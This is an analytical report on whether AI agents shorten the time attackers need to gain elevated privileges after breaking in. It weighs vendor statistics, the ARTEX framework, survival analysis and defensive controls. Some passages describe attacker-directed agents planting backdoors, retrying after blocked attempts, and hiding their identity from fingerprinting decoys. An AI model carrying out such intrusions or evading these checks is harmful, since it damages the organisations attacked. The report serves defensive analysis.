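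Newer models are better at rejecting such instructions, which makes the method less reliable. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, therefore built decoys that identify an agent by how it writes. The agent has to supply some text, such as a short record explaining a change, to get what it is looking for from the decoy. Models differ in how they word and organise such texts.

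The method picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time, versus about 7% for random guessing. The 90% figure includes cases where the agent named its own model when the decoy asked. When the researchers told agents to give a false name, their writing still helped identify them. A separate test identified the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, from four candidates in 92% of runs.

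However, this method assumes that the attacker is an agent and tries to identify which one, so the 90% figure doesn't measure how well it can tell an agent from a person. If someone broke in by hand and asked a chatbot to write the record, the method might well attribute the intrusion to that chatbot's model.

Still, identifying agents by their wording rather than their tempo has a great advantage, because it doesn't assume that agents are faster. If decoys could also recognise people and scripts, researchers could sort intruders by wording and then compare how quickly each group gains elevated privileges.

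### How much of the intrusion was the agent's?

Even a correct yes-or-no label for AI use leaves out how much the AI did. The label would be "yes" both for a person who asks a chatbot to translate an email and for one who leaves an agent to break into a bank. The first intrusion is AI-assisted and the second is agent-driven, and they could differ greatly in speed.

An intrusion can also be correctly labeled agent-driven even though a person carried out the privilege escalation. Suppose an agent spends a week researching the accounting office and finds a way in. A person then takes over and needs six hours to become an administrator. The intrusion counts as agent-driven because the agent did most of the work, but the six hours reflect the person's speed. To measure how agents affect the time from foothold to elevated privileges, investigators need to know whether an agent or a person chose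 the steps in that interval.

The published evidence is rarely that detailed. Unit 42, for example, doesn't say how many decisions the attacker in its case made personally before gaining administrator credentials. The session histories from the South Korean campaign might show this for each victim, since they record what the attacker asked for.

Human intruders in the comparison group may also work faster because they use AI. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) finds that attackers most commonly use AI to generate code or commands, and that this lets some of them reach their objectives faster than before. Agents' speed advantage looks smaller if investigators count these intrusions as human-driven, but classifying them as agent-driven attributes people's work to agents.

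### What rose by 89%?

The best-known figure on AI in intrusions is CrowdStrike's 89% rise in 2025, which the full report describes as an increase "in the number of attacks by AI-enabled adversaries". "AI-enabled" describes the group rather than the attack. CrowdStrike doesn't define the term where it gives the figure, so it isn't clear how much a group has to use AI to qualify.

Suppose a gang carried out 100 attacks in 2024 and 189 in 2025, and used a chatbot to improve its emails in ten of the 2025 attacks. Attacks by this AI-enabled gang rose by 89%, but only ten involved AI, and agents carried out none of them.

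The figure could rise without any additional attacks. If ten groups each carry out 20 attacks a year, and four of them use AI in the first year and eight in the second, attacks by AI-enabled groups double from 80 to 160 while the total stays at 200. CrowdStrike may have avoided this problem by following the same groups over both years, but it doesn't explain how it chose the groups for each year. It does say that most groups that integrated AI increased their attack volume, which suggests that at least part of the rise comes from additional attacks.

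One group could account for much of the increase. CrowdStrike cites FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, its name for a group behind North Korea's fraudulent IT workers, as a leading example of AI use. The group's activity doubled in 2025, and from July 2025 to June 2026 it was responsible for 44% of the intrusions CrowdStrike recorded at technology companies. Its workers use AI to invent personas and do their jobs, not to break in, so many of these cases have no meaningful time from foothold to elevated privileges.

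It is easy to confuse a count of groups with a count of attacks. The headline of CrowdStrike's own press release reports an 89% surge in "AI-enabled attacks", but the text refers to AI-enabled adversaries. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly in the Last Year, Warns CrowdStrike* opens by reporting that the number of AI-enabled attacks nearly doubled. That may be true, but CrowdStrike's figure doesn't show how much the number of attacks grew.

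### Do Mandiant and CrowdStrike disagree about 2025?

CrowdStrike claimed that AI sped up attackers in 2025, and Kutscher judged that breaches that year were not "the direct result of AI", but they were mostly addressing different questions. Suppose the bookkeeper at the accounting office reuses an old password, an intruder buys it, and an agent gets administrator rights in ten minutes instead of six hours. Mandiant could fairly attribute the breach to a human failure, and CrowdStrike would still be right that AI made it faster.

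Kutscher cites research by Google's threat analysts that attackers are using AI to accelerate their operations. His firm and CrowdStrike largely agree about agents in 2025. CrowdStrike writes in the full report that attackers had "evidently not adopted these methods at scale", meaning agents that need little human oversight, and describes growth in intrusions in which people work directly in the victim's systems.

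Kutscher and CrowdStrike both discuss what appears to be the same malware, which CrowdStrike calls LAMEHUG and Google calls PROMPTSTEAL. A Russian state group deployed it against Ukraine, and it used a language model to write commands during the attack. Kutscher lists it as a sign that attackers are adopting AI, while CrowdStrike considered it an experiment and found no meaningful increase in effectiveness over traditional malware.

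The firms differ more on why intrusions got faster. CrowdStrike says in its press release that average breakout time fell to 29 minutes "as AI accelerated attacks", and Meyers calls breakout time the clearest signal of how intrusion has changed. This comes close to treating speed as evidence of AI. Kutscher, by contrast, explains the much steeper fall in hand-off time without invoking AI.

CrowdStrike's yearly averages for criminals, in the full report, give each side some support.

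| Year | Average breakout time | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 98 minutes | – |
| 2022 | 84 minutes | −14% |
| 2023 | 62 minutes | −26% |
| 2024 | 48 minutes | −23% |
| 2025 | 29 minutes | −40% |

The steady fall before 2025 suggests other causes, but the 2025 drop was the largest in percentage terms, as one would expect if AI had started to help attackers. If CrowdStrike is right that few attackers used agents that year, though, most of any such help must have come from chatbots and AI-written scripts. In that case, the fall to 29 minutes is poor evidence about agents, even if it reflects AI use more broadly.

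Both judgements concern 2025, and Google's view has since changed. By 30 October 2026, Google Cloud was describing "a new paradigm of machine-speed intrusions" by attackers using ARTEX and similar frameworks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published on 16 November 2026, reported that agentic activity had crossed a significant threshold. These statements describe how attackers work now and don't revise Mandiant's account of 2025.

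CrowdStrike's figures have become harder to use for this comparison. Its threat hunting reports used to cover only intrusions in which a person worked at the keyboard. The 2026 edition also includes automated attacks and treats the two as a single threat, so the overall count no longer separates human-driven intrusions from the rest. Intrusions rose by about 4% in the new edition, compared with 27% in the previous one, and CrowdStrike attributes the slowdown to attackers investing in more complex campaigns. Because the scope changed, the two percentages can't show whether people at keyboards became less active or whether automated attacks took their place.

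## Why can the published timings not yet settle the question?

Nearly all the published timings describe intrusions from before ARTEX, which the FBI says was released in July 2026. Mandiant's latest figures and CrowdStrike's 29-minute average both cover 2025. Palo Alto Networks' cases end in September 2025 and Sophos's in October 2025. Microsoft's latest Digital Defense Report covers July 2025 to June 2026 (Microsoft, 2026), so it also ends before the release. Some intruders, such as GTG-1002, used agents before ARTEX, but probably too few to change an average.

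Newer data exist, but they are mostly case counts. In *IR trends Q3 2026*, Johnson (2026) reports that ransomware, including attacks stopped before encryption, made up 27% of the cases Cisco Talos's incident responders handled from July to September 2026, compared with at most 20% in each of the previous four quarters. Beazley Security's *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026) shows a 38% rise in reported ransomware incidents from the second quarter of 2026 to the third.

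The security company Rapid7 reported that attackers that quarter began exploiting serious software flaws an average of three days after the flaws became public (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). That period ends roughly when an intruder gets in, which is when the time from foothold to elevated privileges begins.

### Which intrusions get into the data

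An intrusion that nobody finds has no published timing. Suppose agents break into ten offices. In five, they gain administrator rights in ten minutes and set off an alarm. In the other five, they take five hours and go unnoticed. The published median would be ten minutes, while the true median would be 2 hours 35 minutes. If the faster intrusions were the ones that went unnoticed, the published median would be too high instead. The FBI says that ARTEX produces noisy traffic that may trigger alerts, so defenders may well find some kinds of agent-driven intrusion more often than others.

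Investigators may also find an intrusion without learning when it began. Johnson describes spies in telecommunications networks who disabled logging to hide what they were doing. Suppose such an intruder gets in at 09:00 on Monday and gains administrator privileges at 09:00 on Wednesday, but the oldest surviving trace is from 08:40 on Wednesday. An investigator who measures from that trace would record 20 minutes instead of 48 hours.

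Leaving such cases out is safer, but it can bias the result. Slow intrusions are more likely to outlast the logs, so the remaining cases may be faster than those left out. Beazley Security reports that the share of ransomware cases that began with an exploited external service doubled from 14% to 28%, counting only cases where it could determine how the intruder got in. That method is reasonable, but the excluded cases may have begun differently.

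Victims who hire incident-response firms were never a random sample, and the selection changed in October 2026. *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports a Reuters survey of 16 response, technology and insurance firms. Sygnia's chief executive, Guy Segal, told Reuters that his firm turned away as many victims on 29 October alone as it had from January to June.

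Sygnia had no room for new clients that day, but a firm with a little capacity left would probably take the most urgent cases. Suppose a firm can handle 20 cases a month. In June, 20 victims call. In half the cases, a ransomware gang gained administrator rights in two hours, and in the other half, a slower intruder took 20 hours, so the median is 11 hours. In October, 60 victims call, with the same mix of cases, and the firm accepts 20 of the 30 ransomware victims. Its median drops to two hours, although no intruder has become faster.

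Investigators also see some intruders only because those intruders were careless. In October, CrowdStrike described four attackers who had used Claude Code between May and August. Columbus reports that CrowdStrike could see the agents at work because each attacker had left the agent software exposed in open folders. In the attack on an Argentine healthcare organisation, the agent changed its approach and, 17 minutes later, took credentials from the server that controls the organisation's accounts. This is unusually close to a timing of privilege escalation, but the 17 minutes are counted from a blocked attempt rather than from the foothold. Attackers who leave their folders open may also be hastier than others.

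### Records and averages

The most memorable timings are record times, such as CrowdStrike's 27-second breakout. Columbus adds one from Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, who said that in July an agent completed a full attack on one of the company's decoy systems in 12 minutes and 42 seconds. Nobody was trying to keep the agent out of the decoy, and Moses didn't say how long other agents took on it.

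The fastest recorded time tends to fall as the number of intrusions grows, even if no intruder speeds up. Suppose one intrusion in a hundred takes less than a minute, both this year and next. A firm that investigates 50 intrusions has a 39% chance of seeing at least one of these, while a firm that investigates 500 has a 99% chance. The Reuters survey found that most firms had far more breaches in October, so we should expect new records by the end of the year whether or not agents are faster.

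CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, said in September 2026 that he had been wrong to describe the company's record breakout time of 27 seconds as machine speed. According to Columbus, he now describes it as "human speed with better tools".

A figure's denominator sometimes changes as other people repeat it. Pogorelec writes that AI was an operational component in 8% of the *threat reporting* that Rapid7 tracked. A summary of Townsend (2026), in *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*, changes this to 8% of tracked *incidents*. The two percentages can be very different. If 100 reports cover 1,000 incidents, and the eight reports that mention AI cover one incident each, AI appears in 8% of reports but 0.8% of incidents. If one of those eight instead covers a campaign with 300 victims, each counted as an incident, the share of incidents is over 30%.

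One firm's average also can't be compared directly with another's median. Suppose five intruders need 10, 20, 30, 40 and 400 minutes. The average is 100 minutes and the median is 30. If the slowest intruder instead needs 150 minutes, the average halves to 50 and the median stays at 30. Two firms with identical cases could therefore report different trends, with the one using averages reporting that intruders had become twice as fast and the one using medians reporting no change.

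### Faster criminals and a longer dwell time

Even with complete data and a single statistic, the overall figure can rise while the times for the intrusions of interest fall, or the reverse. In the invented sample below, a firm investigates nine intrusions in each of two years. Between those years, criminals adopt agents and the number of espionage cases rises from two to four.

| | First year | Second year |
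|---|---|---|
| Criminals: time to administrator rights | 6 hours each | 1 hour each |
| Criminals: dwell times (days) | 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 16 | 3, 5, 8, 11, 14 |
| Spies: time to administrator rights | 2 days each | 2 days each |
| Spies: dwell times (days) | 100, 140 | 100, 110, 130, 140 |
| Median dwell time, criminals | 10 days | 8 days |
| Median dwell time, spies | 120 days | 120 days |
| Median dwell time, all cases | 12 days | 14 days |

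The criminals gain administrator rights six times as fast as before and victims notice them sooner, while the spies' timings haven't changed. The overall median dwell time still rises from 12 days to 14 because spies now make up four of the nine cases.

The mix of crime and espionage cases can also distort the foothold-to-privilege time. The overall median fell from six hours to one, matching the change among criminals. But if one more of the second year's cases had been espionage instead of crime, the overall median would have been two days, making intruders appear eight times slower than the year before.

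The remedy is to publish separate figures for criminals and spies, or to calculate the overall figure with the same mix of the two in both years. Outsiders can't do the second calculation with the shares in Mandiant's summary, because those are shares of threat clusters (sets of activity that analysts attribute to one intruder). A gang with thirty victims may count the same as a spy group with one.

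Faster attacks can also directly shorten or lengthen dwell time. It falls if a gang sends its ransom note sooner or a noisy agent sets off an alarm on the first morning. It rises if faster escalation lets an intruder hide before defenders notice. Suppose an intruder used to spend three days trying to become an administrator, and defenders usually noticed on the second. With an agent, the same intruder gets administrator rights within an hour, creates accounts that look normal, turns off the logs and goes unnoticed for two months.

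Criminals can also run short of people. Claims Journal reports that an American company agreed to pay a ransomware gang in October, and the gang replied that it was too busy and would return when it had capacity. If agents let a gang break into companies faster than it can negotiate ransoms, it might take longer to send its ransom notes, and its dwell times could rise.

### Other explanations for shorter timings

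Four other changes could have shortened the published timings even without AI agents. More criminal groups arrange hand-offs in advance, more intruders start with stolen accounts, more of the targets are in the cloud, and defenders detect more intrusions themselves.

All four have some support in Mandiant's data. Kutscher reports that 30% of ransomware operations in 2025 began with access from an earlier compromise, twice the share in 2024. He also describes intruders who steal keys and login tokens from software suppliers and use them to enter customers' systems. Victims themselves detected a larger share of intrusions in 2025 than in 2024.

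Stolen keys can affect the average time even more than a fast agent. Suppose half of all intruders need six hours to gain administrator rights and the other half start with a stolen key that already grants them. The average is then three hours. If the share with such keys rises to three-quarters, the average drops to an hour and a half. Intruders look twice as fast, though those who have to escalate still need six hours. A software flaw can have the same effect as a key. In the telecommunications intrusions that Johnson describes, the flaw that let the spies in also let them create privileged accounts.

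Each explanation predicts a different pattern, so good enough data could tell them apart.

| Explanation | How it shortens the timings | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-arranged hand-offs | The second group no longer waits for a sale | Compare only intrusions by a single group |
| Stolen accounts | The intruder starts with more rights | Compare intruders who started with the same rights |
| Cloud targets | The intruder needs fewer steps, and each takes seconds | Compare cloud intrusions only with other cloud intrusions |
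| Better detection | Defenders remove slow intruders before they finish | Include the intruders whom defenders removed |

If agent-driven intrusions were still faster after all four checks, agents would be a much more likely explanation for the speed than they are now. The checks wouldn't rule out every other explanation, since groups that use agents may also be more skilled.

### What the data would have to contain

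For each intrusion, investigators would have to record when the foothold began and when the intruder first gained elevated privileges, using the same definitions every time. They would also need to record the intruder's starting rights, the type of target, the number of groups involved and, if defenders removed the intruder before privileges were elevated, when they did so. They would have to assign the AI grade (human-driven, AI-assisted or agent-driven) using evidence other than speed, to avoid the circular labels described earlier.

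That grade should apply to the steps between foothold and elevated privileges, not to the whole intrusion. In September 2026, attackers used two previously unknown flaws to take full control of a ticketing system at the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a volunteer organisation. By DIVD's account in Columbus, AI agents ran the attack from there. The attackers had the highest rights on that system before the agents took over, though most people would call the intrusion as a whole agent-driven.

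DIVD also published its own response times. It took 19 minutes to detect the attack, 19 hours to mount a first response and another nine hours to contain it. If volunteers can publish these times within weeks, large security firms should be able to publish times for the intruder's steps, at least where the logs survive.

### Counting the intruders who never finished

Some intruders never gain elevated privileges, because defenders remove them or they give up. Leaving them out makes intruders look faster than they are, and treating their last hour as the time they gained privileges is wrong. Medical researchers have the same problem when patients leave a study before it ends, and they solve it with survival analysis, which counts each case for as long as it lasted and then drops it from the calculation.

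Suppose six intruders get into six offices. Four of them gain administrator rights, after 1, 1, 4 and 8 hours. Defenders remove the other two after 2 and 5 hours.

| Hours after foothold | What happens | Intruders still trying until then | Estimated share still without the rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two gain the rights | 6 | 67% |
| 2 | Defenders remove one | 4 | 67% |
| 4 | One gains the rights | 3 | 44% |
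| 5 | Defenders remove one | 2 | 44% |
| 8 | One gains the rights | 1 | 0% |

At four hours, one of the three intruders still trying succeeds, so the estimated share yet to succeed falls by a third, from 67% to 44%. This calculation, called the Kaplan–Meier method, puts the median at the first time the share drops to half or below, which here is four hours. The median of the four successes alone is only 2.5 hours.

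The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that the intruders whom defenders removed would otherwise have progressed like the rest. This assumption fails if defenders mostly catch noisy agents that were about to succeed. Analysts can avoid it by calculating the share of all intruders that had gained the rights by a given time, with defenders at work. After four hours that share was three out of six, or 50%. Kaplan–Meier estimates that 56% would have gained the rights by then if nobody had removed any intruders.

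Survival methods can also handle cases where the time of entry is uncertain. If the logs show only that an intruder got in between 20 minutes and three days before becoming an administrator, the analyst can enter that range instead of guessing or discarding the case. Intruders who already had elevated privileges on entry need to be counted separately, because there is no interval to measure.

Analysts would typically use a Cox model to compare agents with people. Among intruders who don't yet have elevated privileges, the model estimates how much more likely agents are than people to gain them at any given moment, after adjusting for factors such as starting rights and type of target.

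The main obstacle to settling the question is probably what investigators record and release, rather than the number of intrusions. Suppose agents are twice as likely as comparable people to gain elevated privileges at any given moment. By a standard formula, a study with equal numbers of agent-driven and human-driven intrusions would need about 65 that reached elevated privileges to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only 8% of the intrusions were agent-driven, it would need about 220. Adjusting for other differences would raise both numbers, but Sophos's latest report alone covers 661 cases.

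### Before and after July 2026

A simpler study would compare timings from before and after ARTEX came out, but sources disagree even on the release date. The FBI puts it in July, while Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, puts it in August.

Most adoption may have come even later. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet between 1 June and 24 November. About 90% first appeared after the developer withdrew the software on 8 October. Researchers and authorised testers run some of these panels, so this is not a count of attackers. But if attackers adopted ARTEX at a similar pace, a study that began its "after" period in July would include about three months in which few attackers had it.

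The "before" period also includes intrusions involving agents. According to Columbus, CrowdStrike reported on 21 October that it had counted three times as many of these intrusions since the start of July as from January to June. The later period was less than four months long, so the daily rate was nearly five times as high. The article gives no counts for either period, so the increase could be from 10 to 30 or from 1,000 to 3,000, and some of it may come from CrowdStrike looking harder.

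If agents are involved in only a small share of intrusions, a before-and-after comparison could miss even a large effect. Suppose people take six hours to gain administrator rights and agents take one, and agents carry out 8% of the intrusions in the "after" period. The average falls from six hours to 5.6, a change that could easily come from something else, and the median stays at six hours.

Much else changed in the same months. In October, European governments took websites offline after researchers used AI to find old flaws in the programming language PHP, and newly found flaws can also give human intruders a quicker way in. The share of Talos's cases that involved phishing fell from over half to slightly over a third in one quarter. Overworked defenders may also have taken longer to remove intruders. More slow intruders would then have had time to gain elevated privileges, which would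 raise the median time among successful intruders and could hide a real speed-up.

The answer could also depend on whose cases the study used. In the Reuters survey, Cisco's incident volume in October was more than double its average for the year, and Kroll's was 72% higher than in October 2025, but Sophos and Huntress had no increase. Rapid7 had 41% more incidents, though its vice president Christiaan Beek said the number of severe ones stayed flat. If most of Rapid7's additional cases were minor intrusions that never reached elevated privileges, its data would show many more attacks but little about how fast attackers gain those privileges.

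The longest series of timings may end too soon for the comparison. CrowdStrike is moving away from breakout time, according to Columbus, and its president, Michael Sentonas, said in September that "there's no gap left to measure". But the latest published average was 29 minutes, which is still a measurable gap. Adam Meyers said the company was still debating what should replace breakout time. If CrowdStrike stops publishing the average now, the series will have no figure for the first year in which many intruders had agents.

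A better design would follow two sets of groups over the same months, one that adopted agents and one that didn't. Suppose the adopters go from six hours to two while the others go from six hours to four. The others became 1.5 times as fast without agents and the adopters became three times as fast, so agents would account for the remaining factor of two. Events such as the PHP flaws would affect both sets and largely cancel out. The design still assumes that without agents the adopters would have improved at the same pace as the others, which is doubtful if ambitious groups adopt new tools first.

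### Do incident reports record AI?

So far the US agencies have published warnings but not the underlying data, which could be useful for such a study because it wouldn't depend on which victims hire which firm. CISA refers to "numerous incidents" without counting them. According to ThreatRoundup's summary, the FBI's public notice of 5 December gives no number of incidents and names no victims.

American reporting law doesn't specifically require the missing details either. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 directs CISA to collect, among other things, an estimated date range for each incident and a description of the intruder's techniques. A victim could mention an AI agent in that description, but the Act has no separate item for it, and a date range is too coarse to measure an interval of minutes or hours. The Securities and Exchange Commission's 2023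 rule requires listed companies to disclose the nature, scope and timing of a serious incident, but it is meant for investors, who rarely need to know exactly when an intruder gained administrator privileges.

Public databases each have part of the data needed. VERIS, the format behind Verizon's yearly breach report, has fields for the time to compromise, data theft, discovery and containment, but none for the time to elevated privileges. The AI Incident Database collects harms in which AI played a part, so it leaves out the human-driven intrusions needed for comparison.

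In its alert, CISA asks organisations to store their logs on a separate, protected system and to practise preserving evidence. That would save many of the timestamps that investigators now lose. But CISA doesn't ask victims to report when the intruder gained elevated privileges, or whether an agent or a person chose the steps that led to them.

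## Does the kill chain still help defenders when the steps come closer together?

The kill chain's central argument is that a defender can stop an entire attack by blocking any one of its steps. The defender can do that with a control already in place, such as a patch, or by noticing the intruder at one step and responding before the next. Only the second method depends on the time between steps. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) predicts that AI will favour attackers in the near term by compressing key stages. If so, defenders who rely on responding in time should suffer most.

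### A team that needs thirty minutes

Suppose the accounting office now has a security team that needs 30 minutes to detect an intruder and contain the intrusion, which here means cutting the receptionist's computer off from the network. The team prevents privilege escalation if

detection time + containment time < foothold-to-privilege time.

Suppose an intruder gets into a receptionist's computer at 09:00 and the security team cuts it off by 09:30. If the intruder needs six hours to become an administrator, the team is five and a half hours early, but if an agent does it in 20 minutes, the team is ten minutes late. By then the intruder may have created new accounts that still give them access after the team cuts off the computer.

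Now suppose the only route to administrator rights is an old software flaw that the office patched last month. The intruder fails whether the attempt comes at 09:20 or 15:00, and it makes no difference how quickly the team responds.

The faster intruder changes the outcome only for defenders who need between 20 minutes and six hours to respond. A team that responds in ten minutes stops both intruders, and an office where nobody reads the alerts until the next morning stops neither. In *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), security executive Louis Eichenbaum of ColorTokens points out that small operators, such as water utilities and rural hospitals, may employ only a few IT people, none of whom checks for alarms at night. Agents may well bring these operators more attacks, but a night-time response was already likely to come too late.

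Defenders who respond too late to stop one step can still stop a later one. In the example, the intruder needs another hour to reach the payroll server and an hour after that to copy the records. At 09:30 the team can still save the records if it finds the new accounts. It would be too late only if the agent sped up those later steps as well.

The 20 minutes is hypothetical, and the official figure is less alarming for a team this fast. When the FBI launched its 90-day Countershift defence campaign on 30 November, its cyber chief, Brett Leatherman, repeated the figure of under three hours from targeting to privileged access. Otto (2026) notes in *FBI's Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers' use of AI tools* that the announcement did not say how common this was. If the attacker gained the foothold an hour into those three hours, a team that needed 30 minutes could still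 have acted in time.

### Controls that stopped agents

In Unit 42's ransomware case, branch protection stopped the agents from planting backdoors. This setting rejects changes to a company's official code unless they meet set conditions. Nobody had to notice the attempt, so the agents' speed gave them no advantage. Unit 42 also recommends that several people review every such change, but it doesn't say a review stopped this attempt.

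The attack continued anyway because the attacker already had administrator credentials. The agents had also set up overlapping ways to keep access in several parts of the company's systems. The case is good evidence that a control can stop an agent at one step, but also evidence that this may not stop the attack.

In a second example from the FBI, intruders using ARTEX tried to move to domain controllers, the servers that manage accounts on a Windows network, but endpoint protection blocked them. Endpoint protection is security software on each computer that looks for suspicious activity and can stop it. Strictly speaking, it detects and responds, but it does so without waiting for a person. When defenders have to act faster than an agent, whether a defence needs a person to act therefore matters more than whether it counts as prevention or response.

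The FBI doesn't give the number of blocked attempts, but it does report that intruders listed the Windows computers that lacked one company's security software. Suppose the accounting office has such software on 38 of its 40 computers. A person who tries five at random has about a 24% chance of finding an unprotected one, while an agent that checks all 40 will find both. Speed can therefore weaken a preventive control too, if the control has gaps and the agent has time to look for them.

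This favours controls that limit what an intruder can do once inside, however they got in. If the receptionist's account can open only the booking system, it matters less which of forty weaknesses gave the intruder that account. CISA advises giving each account only the permissions it needs and dividing the network into separate parts.

Britain's NCSC goes further and, according to Martin, says good security practice can prevent "nearly everything" it has seen from these frameworks. That may be true, but many organisations have left the same weaknesses open for years. *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026) summarises an earlier NCSC post that explains why. The post borrows security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. One of its examples is getting approval for a firewall change when nobody is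 certain what it might break. The patch in the accounting office worked because somebody had agreed to install it a month earlier.

### Does the noise make up for the speed?

The FBI warns that ARTEX's noisy traffic may trigger alerts, but its speed leaves defenders limited time to coordinate a response before the attackers reach their objective.

A fast, noisy agent gains elevated privileges sooner but is also detected sooner. Which effect matters more depends on how the defending team's 30 minutes divide between detecting an intrusion and containing it. Suppose the team normally needs 20 minutes to detect an intruder and 10 to contain the intrusion. If a noisy agent sets off an alarm after two minutes, the team finishes at minute 12, eight minutes before the agent would have become an administrator at minute 20. But if the team normally detects intruders within two minutes and takes 28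 to decide on a response and carry it out, it finishes eight minutes too late even if it detects the agent instantly. The FBI's use of the word "coordinated" suggests that the bureau is more worried about the second kind of team.

Agents make some of their noise before the foothold, while they are looking for a way in, and this could give defenders a head start. But automated probing is constant on the public internet. Palisade's decoy servers recorded millions of attempts, nearly all from ordinary bots, so a team can't treat every burst of scanning as an emergency.

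The advantage may also be temporary. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security writes that much of the activity is noisy enough for "sophisticated cyber defenders" to detect. Most small offices don't have such defenders, and the Centre expects AI-enabled attacks to become more targeted and harder to detect.

Defenders can also slow the agent down. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, reports that the NCSC recommends rate limits, which cap how many requests an account can make in a given time. Suppose an agent needs 600 requests to become an administrator. At 30 requests a minute, it takes 20 minutes. A cap of ten a minute stretches that to an hour, so the 30-minute team arrives in time. A person who makes two requests a minute would not reach the cap. The original kill chain paper covered this sort of defence by listing "degrade" as one of six ways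 to act against an attack.

A rate limit helps only with steps that pass through the limited service, and it can interfere with a company's own automated tools. But unlike most controls, it affects agents far more than people.

### Who is allowed to pull the plug?

CrowdStrike's 2019 target was for defenders to detect an intruder within one minute, investigate within ten and remove the intruder within an hour. In the example, a team that just met this target would finish at 10:00, forty minutes after the agent became an administrator. The office's team is twice as fast as the target but still too slow to stop the agent.

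The target made sense against the criminals of 2018, who took more than nine hours on average to break out. Detection and investigation would still fit within 20 minutes, but the time allowed for then ending the intrusion no longer does.

Much of the new advice from late 2026 concerns that part. CISA tells organisations to designate people who can carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an incident. The Canadian centre advises deciding in advance who can isolate an account, application, network or service. *FBI Countershift Pushes for Faster Cyber Response* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that the FBI's Countershift campaign urges much the same, including for actions that may interrupt critical services.

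Suppose the office spends 5 of its 30 minutes detecting the intruder, 5 investigating, 15 reaching a manager who can approve disconnecting the computer, and 5 disconnecting it. If the manager approves such actions in advance, the team needs only 15 minutes, without any new technology. That is fast enough to stop the agent that takes 20 minutes, but not one that takes 10.

The table sorts the main advice from CISA and the Canadian centre by how it helps.

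| Purpose | CISA | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security |
|---|---|---|
| Block steps in advance | Patch promptly, limit what is exposed to the internet, use logins that resist phishing, give minimum permissions, divide the network | Patch internet-facing systems, use logins that resist phishing, limit access, review the access of outside applications |
| Notice the intruder sooner | Collect logs centrally, watch for bursts of activity and disabled security tools | Keep logs, watch for unusual sign-ins, new credentials and changes in access |
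| Contain the intrusion sooner | Name people to carry out preapproved and tested actions, rehearse response plans | Decide who can isolate what, practise for incidents that last hours instead of days |
| Recover | Rehearse preserving evidence | Keep tested backups offline or protected |

CISA doesn't set a response time. The Canadian centre comes closer, warning that defenders may soon have only minutes to settle questions they used to be able to talk over first, but it has no equivalent of CrowdStrike's three numbers. This is understandable, because a sensible target depends on how long intruders usually take to gain elevated privileges, and nobody publishes that.

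An intruder with several ways back in can survive a response that closes them one at a time. If there are four and the team closes one every five minutes, the intruder has up to 20 minutes to use the others or create more. Unit 42 therefore recommends automated playbooks, which are prepared sets of actions that revoke credentials, end sessions and isolate cloud accounts simultaneously. CISA advises that responses be tested as well as preapproved. Testing matters as much as preapproval because a company that has never tried such a response may lock out its own staff during an attack.

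### What a false alarm costs

The fastest response is to have software disconnect a computer from the network as soon as an alarm goes off, without waiting for a person. But most alarms may be false, and each false one interrupts somebody's work.

Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *L* the loss avoided by acting at once instead of waiting for a person to check, and *C* the cost of cutting off a system for nothing. Acting automatically is worthwhile if

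*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*,

which means that *p* has to be greater than *C* / (*C* + *L*). The figures below are invented and assume that acting at once on a real alarm avoids a loss of $50,000.

| System the software cuts off | Cost of a false alarm | Share of alarms that must be real |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionist's computer | $100 | 0.2% |
| Online shop | $20,000 | 29% |
| Water plant's control system | $1 million | 95% |

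If one alarm in fifty (2%) is real, the software should cut off the receptionist's computer automatically and leave the other two to a person. A real attack on a water plant could cost far more than $50,000. If acting at once avoided a loss of $5 million, the share of alarms that must be real to justify automatic action would drop to 17%, still much higher than 2%.

The intruder's speed affects *L*. If the intruder needs six hours, waiting 15 minutes for a person to check the alarm costs very little. If *L* is only $10, at least 91% of alarms have to be real to justify automatic containment, even for the receptionist's computer. If the intruder needs only 20 minutes, the same wait may determine whether they become an administrator. The case for automatic containment therefore depends heavily on how much agents have shortened the time from foothold to elevated privileges.

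False alarms may also be getting more common, because companies' own AI agents now generate many of the leads that threat hunters have to check. An attacker who mainly wants to cause disruption could trigger an alarm on purpose so that the defensive response disrupts the company's systems.

Defenders are interested in giving more of this work to AI. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* presents a joint post with the NCSC on uses of AI that include automating response. But *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports a warning from the NCSC's David Chismon that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers. The sums above suggest that this is partly because an attacker's agent can usually try again after a wrong guess, while a wrong guess by a defender's agent may take a hospital's records offline.

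Organisations sometimes knowingly accept such disruption. After finding unauthorised activity on its networks, the Canadian government warned that some public web pages might go offline while it applied security patches, according to The Straits Times. The government could weigh that interruption in advance.

A small utility may have to make the same judgement with no warning. Harry Thomas of the security firm Frenos told Zurier that whoever gets an alert at 2 a.m. may have to work out what they can disconnect without interrupting the water supply. Advance approval doesn't help that person much unless somebody who knows the plant has already answered that question.
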